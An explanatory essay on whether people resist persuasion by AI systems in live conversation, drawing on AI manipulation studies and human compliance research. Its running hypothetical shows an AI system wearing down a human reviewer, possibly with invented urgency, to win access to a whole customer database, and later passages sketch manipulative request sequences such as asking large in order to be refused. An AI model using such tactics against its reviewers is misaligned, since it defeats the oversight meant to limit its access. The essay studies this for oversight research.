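# How reliably people resist persuasion by AI systems in live conversation

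## What it means to resist a request in conversation

Social psychologists study how people get others to agree to requests, mostly by watching humans ask humans, but AI systems now make requests too. For example, a company might let an AI system maintain its billing software on the condition that a human reviewer approves any access to customer records. The system requests access to the whole customer database to trace a fault. The reviewer thinks the request is far too broad and decides to refuse it, but first she asks in the chat window why a sample of the records wouldn't be enough. The system replies that the fault shows up only in rare accounts, which a sample would probably miss. When she raises privacy, it offers to log every query it runs. She asks whether the job can wait until Monday, when her manager is back, and the system tells her that a few hundred customers will be overcharged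 over the weekend. After ten minutes, she approves the request.

Whether she failed at anything depends on facts missing from that story. If the fault was real and nothing narrower would have found it, she corrected her own mistake. If no customer was going to pay too much, she was persuaded by a false claim. She may also have believed none of it and clicked "approve" to end the conversation. The company's records would look the same in all three cases.

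### Changed beliefs and granted requests

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence through communication that changes what a person believes or does. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the word this way to cover both honest argument and manipulation, and add that the person can at least in theory resist. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. The broad sense is more useful here because when an experiment records a changed mind, researchers usually cannot tell which kind of influence changed it.

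Compliance means doing what one was asked to do, whether or not one is convinced. A driver who slows down at the sight of a police car has complied with the speed limit but may not have changed his mind about driving fast. People can also be convinced without complying, as when many people agree that a charity does good work but give it nothing. Evidence that AI systems change beliefs therefore doesn't show that they get people to comply with requests, and researchers have to measure the two separately. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Three of their experiments recorded how far people agreed with a policy, and a fourth recorded how much of a £1 bonus people gave away.

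Coercion works by removing a person's acceptable alternatives. El-Sayed and colleagues describe it as influence through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) studies conversations in which one AI assistant seeks approval from another. Its guide for the people who classify the conversations covers persuasive argument, urgency and pressure in one question and threats in another, with the example "approve or I will have your access revoked". If a human reviewer gave in to that threat, it would show very little about how well she weighs arguments. The AI would also need some power to carry out the threat, which a chatbot usually lacks but a system with administrator rights over her account might have.

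### Where manipulation begins

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by the process each uses. A rational persuader is open about their goals, offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the other person room to deliberate, so they succeed only if the evidence survives that person's scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens the other person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately planting a false belief, is one form of manipulation. On this account, manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, and whether it also leaves them worse off is a separate question.

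The simplest case is the reviewer who changes her mind because of a sound argument and then complies. Rational persuasion like this can still lead to a bad decision when information is incomplete. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded by good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

Suppose instead that the weekend overcharging never happened. If the system invented it to get the reviewer's approval, this is deception and also creates false urgency. But language models also make false statements by mistake, and the definitions treat these differently. The DeepMind paper's wording ("deliberately") seems to require something like intent. The 2024 definition, which shares two authors with that paper, depends on whether the output misrepresents information or exploits biases in ways likely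 to degrade the person's decision-making. An honest error could therefore count as manipulation under the 2024 definition but not under the DeepMind paper's. The difference matters less for the reviewer, since her approval rests on a falsehood either way and she will probably not notice. When Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims that persuaders had made, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

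The reviewer who gives in without changing her belief is harder to classify. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses at length an influential account that defines manipulation as hidden influence, and nothing here was hidden. But the entry also points out that nagging and guilt trips are hard not to notice, and people commonly call them manipulative anyway. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as a form of pressure. If the system kept bringing up the overcharged customers to make her feel guilty, the pressure account fits, and "appeals to guilt" is also among the eight manipulative tactics that the DeepMind researchers looked for. If the system just kept answering politely while she grew tired of typing, it is hard to identify a manipulator. In both cases she granted a request that she believed she should refuse, which a questionnaire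 about her beliefs would not detect.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that defining manipulation as influence that bypasses someone's reasoning covers both too much and too little. It would include ordinary testimony, which people accept without much conscious deliberation, and miss some real cases of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises a similar worry about an earlier definition, which might include a story that plays on the reader's emotions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead emphasizes influence without the target's full awareness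 or understanding, and acknowledges that harmful manipulation is difficult to separate from legitimate influence.

In the DeepMind paper, researchers used a language model to label manipulative tactics in the conversations. Its labels were right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set heavy with borderline cases they matched those of human labellers only 57% of the time. The humans didn't agree with one another either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between experts and lay raters was −0.046, and agreement between experts and the language model was 0.15. Counts of blatant manipulation are therefore fairly trustworthy, much more so than counts of subtle manipulation.

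### Resisting well

Reliable resistance means refusing the requests one should refuse while still granting those one should grant. Sticking to a refusal doesn't always count as resisting well, because the refusal may have been wrong. Under this definition, a reviewer may change her mind as often as she likes, but she resists badly if she holds out against a sound argument for a repair that customers need.

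To judge how well a reviewer resists bad requests, we need to know both how many bad requests she approves and how many good ones. Suppose she receives fifty requests, ten of which she should refuse. If she refuses all fifty, she stops every bad request but also blocks forty legitimate ones. If she approves all fifty, the forty legitimate requests go through, but so do the ten bad ones. She could follow either policy without reading the requests, so neither shows any judgement.

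*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) compared how people respond to AI advisers with and without hidden goals. Each of 120 participants made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which files to open to a coding assistant, which business strategy to pitch, and where to invest. In two of the four, picked at random, the adviser had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's task. In the others it simply helped. Advisers with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time, but only 30.4% when a second AI model monitored the chat and privately warned the participant about manipulation. The warnings also made people warier of the honest advisers, whose success rate dropped by 8.6 percentage points, an effect the study would have missed if it had measured only resistance to manipulation.

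A good answer is sometimes neither yes nor no. In the file-access task, participants who received warnings about an honest assistant tended to offer something narrower, such as uploading particular files, instead of refusing. The billing reviewer could have done something similar, but she would probably have received little credit for it in a tally of approvals and refusals.

All of this assumes someone knows which requests should be granted. The experimenters knew because they wrote the scenarios and made one job candidate stronger than the other. A reviewer at work has no known right answer to check her decision against, which is partly why it is still an open question whether oversight should rely on her judgement alone.

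### What conversation adds to a message

In conversation, the system gave a tailored reply to each of the reviewer's objections about the sample, the privacy risk and the delay. If it had sent its request as a memo, she would have read it and refused, and her objections would have gone unanswered. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that generative AI changes the risk partly because a system can adjust its approach during the exchange, in response to what the user has just written.

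People in a conversation are also expected to reply. They can ignore a memo, but silence in a chat is awkward, and a bare "no" invites "why not?". Experiments build this expectation into the software. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the two sides took strict turns, people could leave only after the second turn, and the session ended after four minutes of inactivity.

Small concessions can also accumulate. Once the reviewer has accepted that a sample would miss the fault, the discussion moves on to how to make full access safe, and the question of whether to allow it at all is partly forgotten. El-Sayed and colleagues worry that influence in long exchanges can proceed in steps too small to notice. The file-access task in the warden experiment had a somewhat similar structure, since participants made decisions at points during the conversation and then kept talking to the assistant.

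Simon reports that in a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK, conversations with AI systems changed political attitudes 41% to 52% more than single static messages did, depending on the model. Conversations differ from static messages in more ways than answering objections, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from those answers.

### Reading the measurements

The simplest measure of resistance is the refusal rate, the share of people who refuse when asked. If forty reviewers receive the same request and fourteen refuse, the refusal rate is 35%. Whether that rate is desirable depends on the request.

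Researchers mostly measure changes in belief as a percentage-point shift. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and rate it again. Suppose two groups both start at an average of 40. One talks with a persuasive AI system and ends at 52, while the other has an unrelated chat and ends at 43. The shift is 52 − 43 = 9 points rather than 12, because people moved three points even without the persuasion. An average shift of 9 could mean that everyone moved by about 9 points, or that one person in five moved by 45 and the rest didn't move. Percentage points also differ from percentages. If a static message shifts people by 6 points, a conversation that is 50% more effective shifts them by 9.

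Percentage points can also measure donations. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, one percentage point meant that people gave away, on average, one more penny of their £1 bonus.

Odds ratios are the statistic readers misread most. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so 1 means no difference. In an investment task, Akbulut and colleagues counted people who first favoured one fund and then switched to the one the researchers were promoting. Among those who talked with a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, 327 switched and 175 did not, compared with 153 and 282 among those who only read information cards.

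(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) = 1.87 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 3.44

The odds of switching were more than three times as high in one group as in the other, but the probability was less than double, since 65% switched in one and 35% in the other. The ratio of odds is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 2.63 to 4.51. It excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference. These figures don't measure how people came to switch. The DeepMind researchers call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because it also counts people whom an honest argument moved.

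The group that read the cards is the control group. If participants are assigned at random, a control group shows what would have happened without the treatment, so the meaning of a result depends on what the control group did. In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, control participants chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic, so those shifts measure persuasion against no persuasion. The DeepMind cards presented arguments for one side, so the 3.44 figure compares an AI conversation with one-sided reading material. Its size is therefore not comparable with that of a percentage-point shift from the other study.

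Preregistration guards against researchers measuring many things and reporting only the one that looks impressive. They publish their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before collecting any data, so readers can check the report against the plan. Often only part of a paper is preregistered. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments but not the follow-up survey months later. In the warden study, the drop from 65.4% to 30.4% came from a test of a preregistered prediction, but Wachowiak and colleagues had listed the effect on honest advisers as an exploratory question, so the 8.6-point downside is the more tentative finding.

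## Why people agree to what they expected to refuse

Psychologists compare two groups to study the gap between how people expect to respond to a request and how they actually respond. One group receives the request. The other only hears about it and says how they, or a reasonable person, would respond. The second group usually predicts far more refusals than occur in the first.

Police in the United States may search a person without a warrant or grounds for suspicion if that person voluntarily agrees. These searches make up over 90% of warrantless searches, according to *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019). Courts increasingly decide whether someone agreed voluntarily by considering whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse, so a judge has to imagine the encounter. Sommers and Bohns ran experiments to test how well people can imagine whether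 someone in that situation would feel free to refuse.

### Handing over the phone

In the first study, an experimenter asked each of 103 students who had come to a university laboratory, "can you please unlock your phone and hand it to me?" The experimenter, another undergraduate in ordinary clothes, said they would need to take the phone outside for a moment "to check for some things". Another 100 students, the forecasters, met the same experimenters in the same laboratory, read a description of the request, and said whether they would hand over their phone and whether a reasonable person would.

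Of the 103 people who got the request, 100 complied. Only 27.6% of the forecasters said they would have complied, and only 14.1% thought a reasonable person would.

Most people complied without visible struggle. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 handed over the phone without hesitating, 15 hesitated but said nothing, and 28 asked a question first, often just to check the instructions ("Unlock it?"). Fewer than ten asked what the search was for, and two voiced unease or an objection. Of all the participants, 78% used their phones for banking, and half stored passwords or similar information on them. Afterwards, people rated how free they had felt to refuse, on a scale from 1 to 7 that combined several questions. Their ratings averaged 3.3, while forecasters' predictions for themselves averaged 4.1.

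Students may trust a university laboratory more than they would trust a stranger elsewhere, and Sommers and Bohns concede that this could have raised compliance. To check whether people also underestimate compliance outside the laboratory, they used police records. Over six months in 2006, officers in Los Angeles asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. The researchers told 99 people online how many drivers had been asked and offered a $1 bonus for a nearly exact guess of how many had agreed. The average guess was 65%. People underestimated compliance in both settings, though drivers and students may have complied for different reasons, since armed officers apply a kind of pressure that students in street clothes don't.

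It is less clear that the students acted against their own wishes. The experimenter brought each phone back after five seconds, and the university's ethics board limited what could happen to it. Some students may have sensed this and not minded much. If so, the forecasters misjudged how they would feel about the request rather than how firmly they would resist it. Sommers and Bohns think this unlikely. They point out that in their second study, people who got the request thought a reasonable person would be less likely to comply than they themselves had been. But 75% of those people still said a reasonable person would hand over the phone, and only 17 of the 91 who complied thought otherwise. Some who complied may have been justifying what they had just done. Even so, the evidence for the prediction error is much stronger than the evidence that people did something they wanted to refuse.

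### Telling people they may refuse

Perhaps the students thought they had no choice. In the second study, the experimenter told half of the 200 students, "You have the right to refuse", and added that refusing wouldn't affect their participation or payment. The table gives the results of both studies by Sommers and Bohns.

| Phone request | Forecasters who said they would comply | Forecasters who said a reasonable person would | People who complied |
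|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 27.6% | 14.1% | 97.1% |
| Study 2, no notice of the right to refuse | 12.2% | 26.5% | 90.4% |
| Study 2, with notice | 30.4% | 39.1% | 83.0% |

Of the 53 people who received a notice telling them their rights, 9 refused, compared with 5 of the 52 who received no notice. The difference is not statistically significant, but with groups this small, the notice's true effect could have been anywhere from a slight increase in compliance to a decrease of about 20 percentage points. The study therefore rules out that telling people their rights makes most of them refuse, but not that it has a modest benefit.

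Of the people who heard the notice, 81% were sure they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of those who didn't hear it. Most people who knew they could refuse still complied. Forecasters and people who got the request also had similar beliefs about the penalty for refusing, so those beliefs can't explain the gap between forecast and actual compliance.

Surprisingly, the share of forecasters who said they would hand over their phones rose from 12.2% to 30.4% when the request included a notice that they could refuse, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Perhaps a requester who mentions the right to refuse seems more trustworthy. The gap between predicted and actual compliance shrank from 78 percentage points to 53, mostly because the predictions rose.

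Police data fit this result. Sommers and Bohns describe Illya Lichtenberg's study of highway stops in Ohio, where the state began requiring officers to tell drivers they were free to leave before asking to search. Drivers kept consenting at about the same rate. Many later said they hadn't believed the officer and expected a search either way. The laboratory participants mostly believed the experimenter, so disbelief can't be the whole explanation.

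### Other requests, other people

A study of undergraduates and their phones is a narrow basis for a claim about people in general. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) ran three more preregistered experiments. In the first, the experimenter asked to read the search history on people's web browsers. Among people who only predicted their response, 27% said they would agree, but 92% of those who were actually asked did. The gap appeared again when the experimenter asked to search purses, backpacks and other bags. It also appeared in a more representative sample, and offering forecasters money for accurate predictions didn't remove it.

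Bohns had expected the phone request to fail. "Two weeks went by before the first person said no," she told Greco (2024), in *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent*, a Cornell University release about the 2024 experiments. Greco also reports that in one of the experiments, forecasters guessed that 44% of people would comply, and people who had just received the request themselves guessed 67%, but 95% complied. Receiving the request made people's estimates more accurate, but they were still too low.

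People who make requests also underestimate how often others will agree. In *If you need help, just ask* (Flynn and Lake, 2008), participants predicted how many people would agree to help them, then went out and asked. They underestimated agreement by as much as 50%. The favours were ordinary ones, such as filling in a questionnaire or lending a phone, but later experiments included unethical requests. In one, described in *For a Dollar, Would You…?* (Bohns, Newark and Xu, 2016), participants asked people to vandalize a library book. By 2016, participants in this line of research had approached more than 14,000 strangers, and *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (Bohns, 2016) put the average underestimate at 48%. Researchers have replicated the error in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and China, though Bohns and her collaborators did much of this work.

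A study of job interviews is closer to the reviewer's situation because it compares what people say they would refuse with what others in that position do. Sommers and Bohns report that Woodzicka and LaFrance described an interview with sexually harassing questions to about 200 people, and 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one. When an interviewer asked other participants such questions, none refused. But people in an interview want the job, which gives them a reason to answer that the phone participants didn't have.

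### Why refusing is awkward

Bohns attributes the error mainly to the awkwardness of saying no. A refusal can suggest that the request was improper or that the requester isn't trustworthy, and it embarrasses both people. Many would rather grant a request they dislike than face that awkwardness. The person who asks tends to miss this pressure because asking is uncomfortable in its own way. Bohns, Newark and Xu argue that requesters who feel anxious take the feeling as a sign that they are asking for a lot. They apologize and thank people profusely, which makes the favour seem even bigger, while the people they ask politely insist that it's no trouble.

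Offering money seems to make requesters less anxious. *Why "Yes" Is More Powerful Than "No"*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that strangers were as likely to deface the library book for a dollar as for nothing. But participants who could offer the dollar felt more comfortable asking and predicted the outcome much more accurately.

Awkwardness also helps explain why people overestimate how likely they are to refuse. People who are calm find it hard to imagine how they will act when embarrassed or afraid. Sommers and Bohns cite an experiment by Van Boven and colleagues in which people said well in advance that they would be willing to dance on stage, then became less willing when the day came. People who had just watched a frightening film predicted their own reluctance better, apparently because they were already a little anxious.

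The students may also have deferred to the experimenter as an authority, even one their own age, or complied out of habit. On habit, Sommers and Bohns cite a study by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people waiting for a photocopier let someone go first as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one. The phone request was also a favour plus a vague reason. These explanations could all be partly true, and the phone experiments weren't designed to separate them. But in the street requests, strangers agreed to help people who had no authority, which is evidence against authority as the main cause.

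### Requests by email

If people comply because refusing someone to their face is awkward, they should refuse more often when they can't see the requester. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire. Students who asked in person expected about five people to agree, and about seven did. Those who asked by email far overestimated compliance. They also expected five or six people to agree, but their 190 emails produced only four completed questionnaires, an average of 0.2 per student.

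A second experiment gave a less extreme result. Each requester asked seven people, who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for $1, to do extra proofreading for free. In person, requesters expected 4.4 of the seven to agree, and 5.4 did. By email, they expected 4.1 to agree, and 2.4 did. The email figure is uncertain because only 44 of the 210 people on the list completed the paid questionnaire, and the researchers filled out the group by resampling from those 44. They reached the same conclusions from the raw data.

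The reversal arose because requesters did not foresee how little strangers would trust an emailed request, which is not quite the reason the awkwardness account would suggest. Requesters already knew that people would find it easier to refuse by email. People rated their trust in the requester at 5.7 in person and 4.4 by email, while requesters expected no real difference. The discomfort ratings are also a problem for the awkwardness account. Face to face, requesters rated the discomfort of refusing at 3.6 and the people they asked rated it at 3.4, so requesters did not underrate it, yet they still expected too few people to agree. However, most of the people asked had said yes and had to imagine how refusing would have felt.

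A live chat falls somewhere between a face-to-face request and an emailed one. It hides the other party's face and voice, as email does, but the other party is waiting for an answer. Low compliance with emailed requests is therefore not good evidence that people can easily refuse in a chat. Whether people find it awkward to refuse a machine at all is a separate question.

### How people say no

The experiments count refusals but don't show how people refuse. Conversation analysts study this in recordings of real talk, down to the pauses. They have found that people usually accept an invitation or a request quickly, often in a word. When refusing, people tend to wait a moment, say "well" or something appreciative, and then give a reason, often a circumstance beyond their control. For example, someone who doesn't want to go to a party might say, "That's really kind, but I've got an early start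 tomorrow."

Kitzinger and Frith (1999), in *Just Say No?*, used this research to criticize programmes that taught young women to refuse sex with a plain "no". They argued that the programmes were asking women to refuse in a way that is unusual and rude in ordinary conversation. They also argued that listeners understand a softened refusal perfectly well, so a man who presses on can't claim he misunderstood.

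Still, softening a refusal gives a persistent requester something to respond to. If a guest cites an early start, the host can suggest coming for just an hour. The guest then has to find another reason or admit that the first wasn't the real one. Davidson (1984), in *Subsequent Versions of Invitations, Offers, Requests, and Proposals*, showed that speakers often treat even a short silence as a sign of a coming refusal and improve their offer before the other person has said anything.

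The billing reviewer's conversation followed this pattern. She never told the system that she refused, but only raised objections, and each one named an obstacle the system could remove. Giving reasons makes a refusal easier to overturn, whether the refusal is right or wrong. If she had written, "I'm not approving this today", the system would have had less to answer, but she would also have learned less about whether the request was justified.

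Humă, Stokoe and Sikveland (2019), in *Persuasive Conduct*, analysed 153 cold calls in which salespeople tried to arrange meetings with potential clients. The callers used two techniques to deal with refusals in advance. They often led up to the request with background that the client could go along with before knowing what the caller wanted. They also made the meeting sound like a small imposition, which left the client with fewer grounds for refusing. Getting someone to grant a small request first is a different technique, studied in separate experiments. Recordings like these show how salespeople handle resistance, but without a comparison group they can't show how many meetings a given technique secures.

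### Arguing with Milgram's experimenter

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s produced much longer recordings of people trying to refuse. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The other man was an accomplice, and the shocks were fake. If the participant objected, the experimenter worked through four scripted replies, which began with a polite instruction to continue and ended with the claim that the participant had no other choice. In the first version Milgram published, 26 of 40 participants went up to the highest setting, 450 volts. Sommers and Bohns note that 39 psychiatrists Milgram surveyed beforehand also vastly underestimated how many people would go that far.

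The usual lesson drawn from Milgram's experiments is that people obey authority. Sommers and Bohns mention a rival reading by John Sabini and colleagues, who argue that participants couldn't bring themselves to tell the experimenter that what he was asking was immoral. Fewer participants continued to the end when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, which supports this reading. But distance may also weaken authority, so the telephone result doesn't settle which reading is right.

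The obedient participants resisted too. Hollander (2015), in *The Repertoire of Resistance*, analysed recordings of 117 sessions and identified six ways in which participants held back, from subtle ones such as falling silent, sighing or laughing to open attempts to stop. Participants who went to 450 volts and those who broke off used all six, but those who broke off tried openly to stop far more often and tended to start resisting earlier. The difference in open attempts is partly true by definition, since leaving an experiment usually involves trying to stop. Still, it suggests that hesitating and sounding unhappy were not enough to end the session. The experimenter could treat a sigh or a worried question as a delay, reassure the participant and carry on.

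Gibson (2013), in *Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, found that the experimenter often left his script and argued, and that some participants drew him into something like a negotiation over whether to go on. Successful refusers sometimes removed the grounds for continuing, for instance by offering to return their payment. The experimenter's most forceful line, that the participant had no other choice, worked very badly, as participants answered that they did have a choice and stopped. Gibson concludes that the sessions have more to do with persuasion than with following orders. Comparing that line with the experimenter's others isn't a fair test, however, because he saved it for people who had already resisted three times.

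Milgram's experimenter kept pushing after participants objected, whereas the phone experimenters accepted the first refusal. An AI system that answers each objection is more like Milgram's experimenter, although it may have no authority over the person.

### A little talk beforehand

Even small talk can make people more likely to agree to a request. *Dialogue Involvement as a Social Influence Technique* (Dolinski, Nawrat and Rudak, 2001) reports four experiments in which, before making a request, a stranger either drew people into a short exchange or simply talked at them. Those who had the exchange were more likely to agree.

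One explanation for why dialogue makes people more likely to agree to a stranger's request is that people mostly have dialogues with friends and acquaintances, while strangers tend to deliver monologues, such as a sales pitch or a charity appeal. In a dialogue, people slip into treating the stranger as someone they know, and people normally do small favours for those they know. If this is right, the requester doesn't need to say anything persuasive, and a chat would make people more compliant than a written notice with the same content. The dialogue might instead work by making people like the stranger a little more, which is harder to separate from the habit of treating them as an acquaintance.

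### Imagining a refusal and deciding on one

The forecasters in the phone experiments imagined a request they didn't expect to receive, and few of them can have resolved to refuse it. The people who did receive the request had no warning, so they couldn't decide in advance how to answer. The 97% compliance rate therefore measures how people respond to a surprising request from a polite stranger, not how often they give in after firmly deciding to refuse.

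The billing reviewer had made a decision, and refusing requests was part of her job. She knew they would come, and nobody would think her rude for turning one down. All of this should make her more likely to refuse than a student taking part in a study, although the students only had to refuse once.

An older experiment suggests that thinking about a request beforehand can change the answer. Sherman (1980), in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*, had students predict whether they would write an essay against their own views if someone asked them to. Like the phone forecasters, they predicted too many refusals, judging by how often students who had made no prediction agreed. But when the request later came, they mostly acted as they had predicted, so fewer of them agreed than in the other group. Saying that they would refuse seems to have helped these students do it. However,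 they faced only a single request, from someone who didn't argue with their reasons.

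## Commitment: how an earlier yes weakens a later no

A reviewer at work usually hears from the same system many times, and her answer to one request can affect her answer to the next. Psychologists have studied several ways of sequencing requests. In foot-in-the-door, the requester first gets agreement to a small request, then makes a larger one. In low-ball, the requester gets agreement, then reveals that the request is less attractive than it seemed. In door-in-the-face, the requester first asks for something so large that people refuse, then asks for less.

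### Questions about soap

For *Compliance without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) telephoned four groups of 36 women in Palo Alto, California, and said they were calling for a consumers' group. They asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to list every household product she owned. The men would be free to go through the cupboards. The researchers varied what happened three days before this request and measured how many women in each group agreed to it.

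| First call | Women who granted the large request |
|---|---|
| Caller asked eight questions about household soaps, and the woman answered | 52.8% (19 of 36) |
| Woman agreed to answer the questions, but the caller didn't ask them | 33.3% (12 of 36) |
| Caller described the group and its survey but requested nothing | 27.8% (10 of 36) |
| No first call | 22.2% (8 of 36) |

The third row shows whether women agreed simply because they had heard from the group before. Familiarity seems to have added little, since only two more women complied than among those who got no first call. Answering the questions more than doubled compliance compared with getting no first call.

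The women in the second row, who only agreed to answer, complied less often than those who did answer. This suggests that doing the favour matters more than promising it, but the difference is seven women and could easily be due to chance. Even the main comparison, 52.8% against 22.2%, is imprecise because the groups are so small. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 52 percentage points.

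### Learning the cost afterwards

Burger and Caputo (2015) illustrate the low-ball technique with a car sale. The customer and the salesperson agree on a price, and then the salesperson claims to have discovered that the dealership would lose money, so the car will cost $500 more. Many customers who would have rejected the higher price at the start now pay it.

Cialdini, Cacioppo and colleagues (1978) tested this in *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance* by inviting students to take part in an experiment that began at seven in the morning. When the caller mentioned the time at once, 31% agreed. When the caller got a yes before mentioning the time, 56% still agreed, although they were free to change their minds. Students in the second group were also more likely to turn up (53%, compared with 24% of the first group).

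In Freedman and Fraser's experiment, the two requests were for different favours. Here there was only one favour, which became more demanding after the students agreed to it. The students had only agreed at that point, and agreeing alone had little clear effect on the Palo Alto women. One possible reason for the difference is that a student who pulled out had to break an agreement, whereas a woman who refused to have her cupboards searched did not.

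An AI system could produce a low-ball sequence without planning to. Suppose a reviewer gives it permission to repair a billing fault, and halfway through it finds that the repair requires taking the payment page offline. The system reports this honestly, but the reviewer has already said yes. If the experimental findings apply here, she will be more likely to accept the outage than if she had known about it from the start.

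### Starting with a request people refuse

In *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (1975), Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues stopped students on a university campus and asked them to work unpaid with young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. Nobody agreed. The requester then asked them to accompany a group of young offenders to the zoo for one afternoon, and 50% agreed. Only 16.7% agreed when the zoo trip was the only request.

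Commitment can't explain this result. The students had just refused to help young offenders, so anyone who wanted to act consistently should have refused again. Cialdini and colleagues proposed that the students were returning a concession. The requester had asked for less, and most people feel they should respond to a concession with one of their own.

People might also have agreed to the zoo trip because it seemed small next to two years of volunteering. To check this, the researchers described both favours to another group before asking whether they would do either. Only 25% agreed to the zoo trip, so the contrast alone explains little of the effect. In a second experiment, compliance was about 56% when the same person made both requests, about 11% when someone new made the smaller one, and about 32% when there was no large request beforehand. People apparently feel they owe a concession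 only to the person who made one. Having refused the large request may even have made people more likely to refuse someone new, though the groups were small.

For the billing reviewer, the equivalent would be a system that asks for permanent administrator rights, accepts her refusal, and then asks for the whole customer database for one weekend. She might see that as a reasonable compromise. An honest negotiator may also ask for less after hearing an objection, so the sequence alone isn't evidence of manipulation. It is manipulative if the system asked for administrator rights in order to be refused.

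### What carries over from one request to the next

Psychologists disagree about why the foot-in-the-door technique works. On the self-perception account, people learn what they are like partly from what they do. A woman who has answered a stranger's questions concludes that she is someone who helps with such things, and acts on that when the next request comes. A simpler explanation is that people want to be consistent, or at least to appear consistent. A third is that the favour may create a tie to the requester. Macmillan's textbook chapter *14.3 Effects of Others' Requests* distinguishes trust, commitment or compassion towards the person asking from commitment to a cause, and suggests that each matters in some situations.

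If people agree to the larger request because they feel tied to the first requester, the effect should disappear when someone else makes it. Freedman and Fraser tested this in a second experiment by asking homeowners to put a large sign urging careful driving on their front lawns. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had put up a small sign about safe driving for a different person two weeks earlier. Nearly half agreed even if the first request had been to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful. A new view of themselves as people who support good causes could explain this last result, but obligation to the first requester or commitment to road safety can't.

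Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To comply or not comply*, tested self-perception using both small and large first requests. They telephoned 30 people with a request to answer 8 survey questions, which almost anyone would grant, and 32 others with a request to answer 50, which almost nobody would. A different organisation then asked everyone to answer 30 questions. About half of the people who had first received the small request agreed, compared with about a third of a control group that had received no earlier request and about a fifth of those who had first received the large one. People who had refused once seem to have become less willing to help, as one would expect if they had drawn a conclusion about themselves. In this case a large first request reduced compliance because the second requester hadn't conceded anything.

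Dolinski (2009) objects that the self-perception account ignores everything that happens between the two requests. In two simple studies, he showed that people normally face several requests a day, granting some and refusing others. It is hard to see why a short survey about soap should shape a woman's view of herself three days later, when she has since turned down a neighbour and lent money to her sister. The objection is weaker for a chat, where a second request may follow within minutes. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, defends the account but suggests two separate foot-in-the-door strategies with different mechanisms, which would help explain why the experiments' results differ.

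The desire to be consistent is difficult to separate from self-perception. Someone who wants to be consistent in her own eyes will behave much like someone whose first yes changed how she sees herself, no matter who makes the second request. Someone who wants to look consistent to others should be more likely to agree to the second request if the person making it saw her agree to the first.

The low-ball technique depends much more on who makes the request. According to *Low-ball*, a guide on Changing Minds, Burger and Petty (1981) found that the same person must make both requests for it to work. This supports the idea that people feel they still owe the requester something. Burger and Caputo think several causes probably contribute, including commitment to the decision and a wish to make a good impression.

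In an approval process, sending a revised request through a different AI system might therefore weaken a low-ball or door-in-the-face sequence, because the reviewer would feel no obligation to the new system. It would probably do less against foot-in-the-door, because the reviewer's self-image stays the same when the requester changes. No experiment described here tested this with AI systems, and people may distinguish less sharply between two AI systems than between two humans.

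### How large the effects are

Later researchers have mostly found much smaller effects than Freedman and Fraser did. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and found that nearly half had produced no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. Meta-analyses of foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face have generally put the average correlation between using the technique and compliance at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. When about half of people comply overall, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 10 percentage points, such as 55% against 45%. Freedman and Fraser's main result from 1966 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

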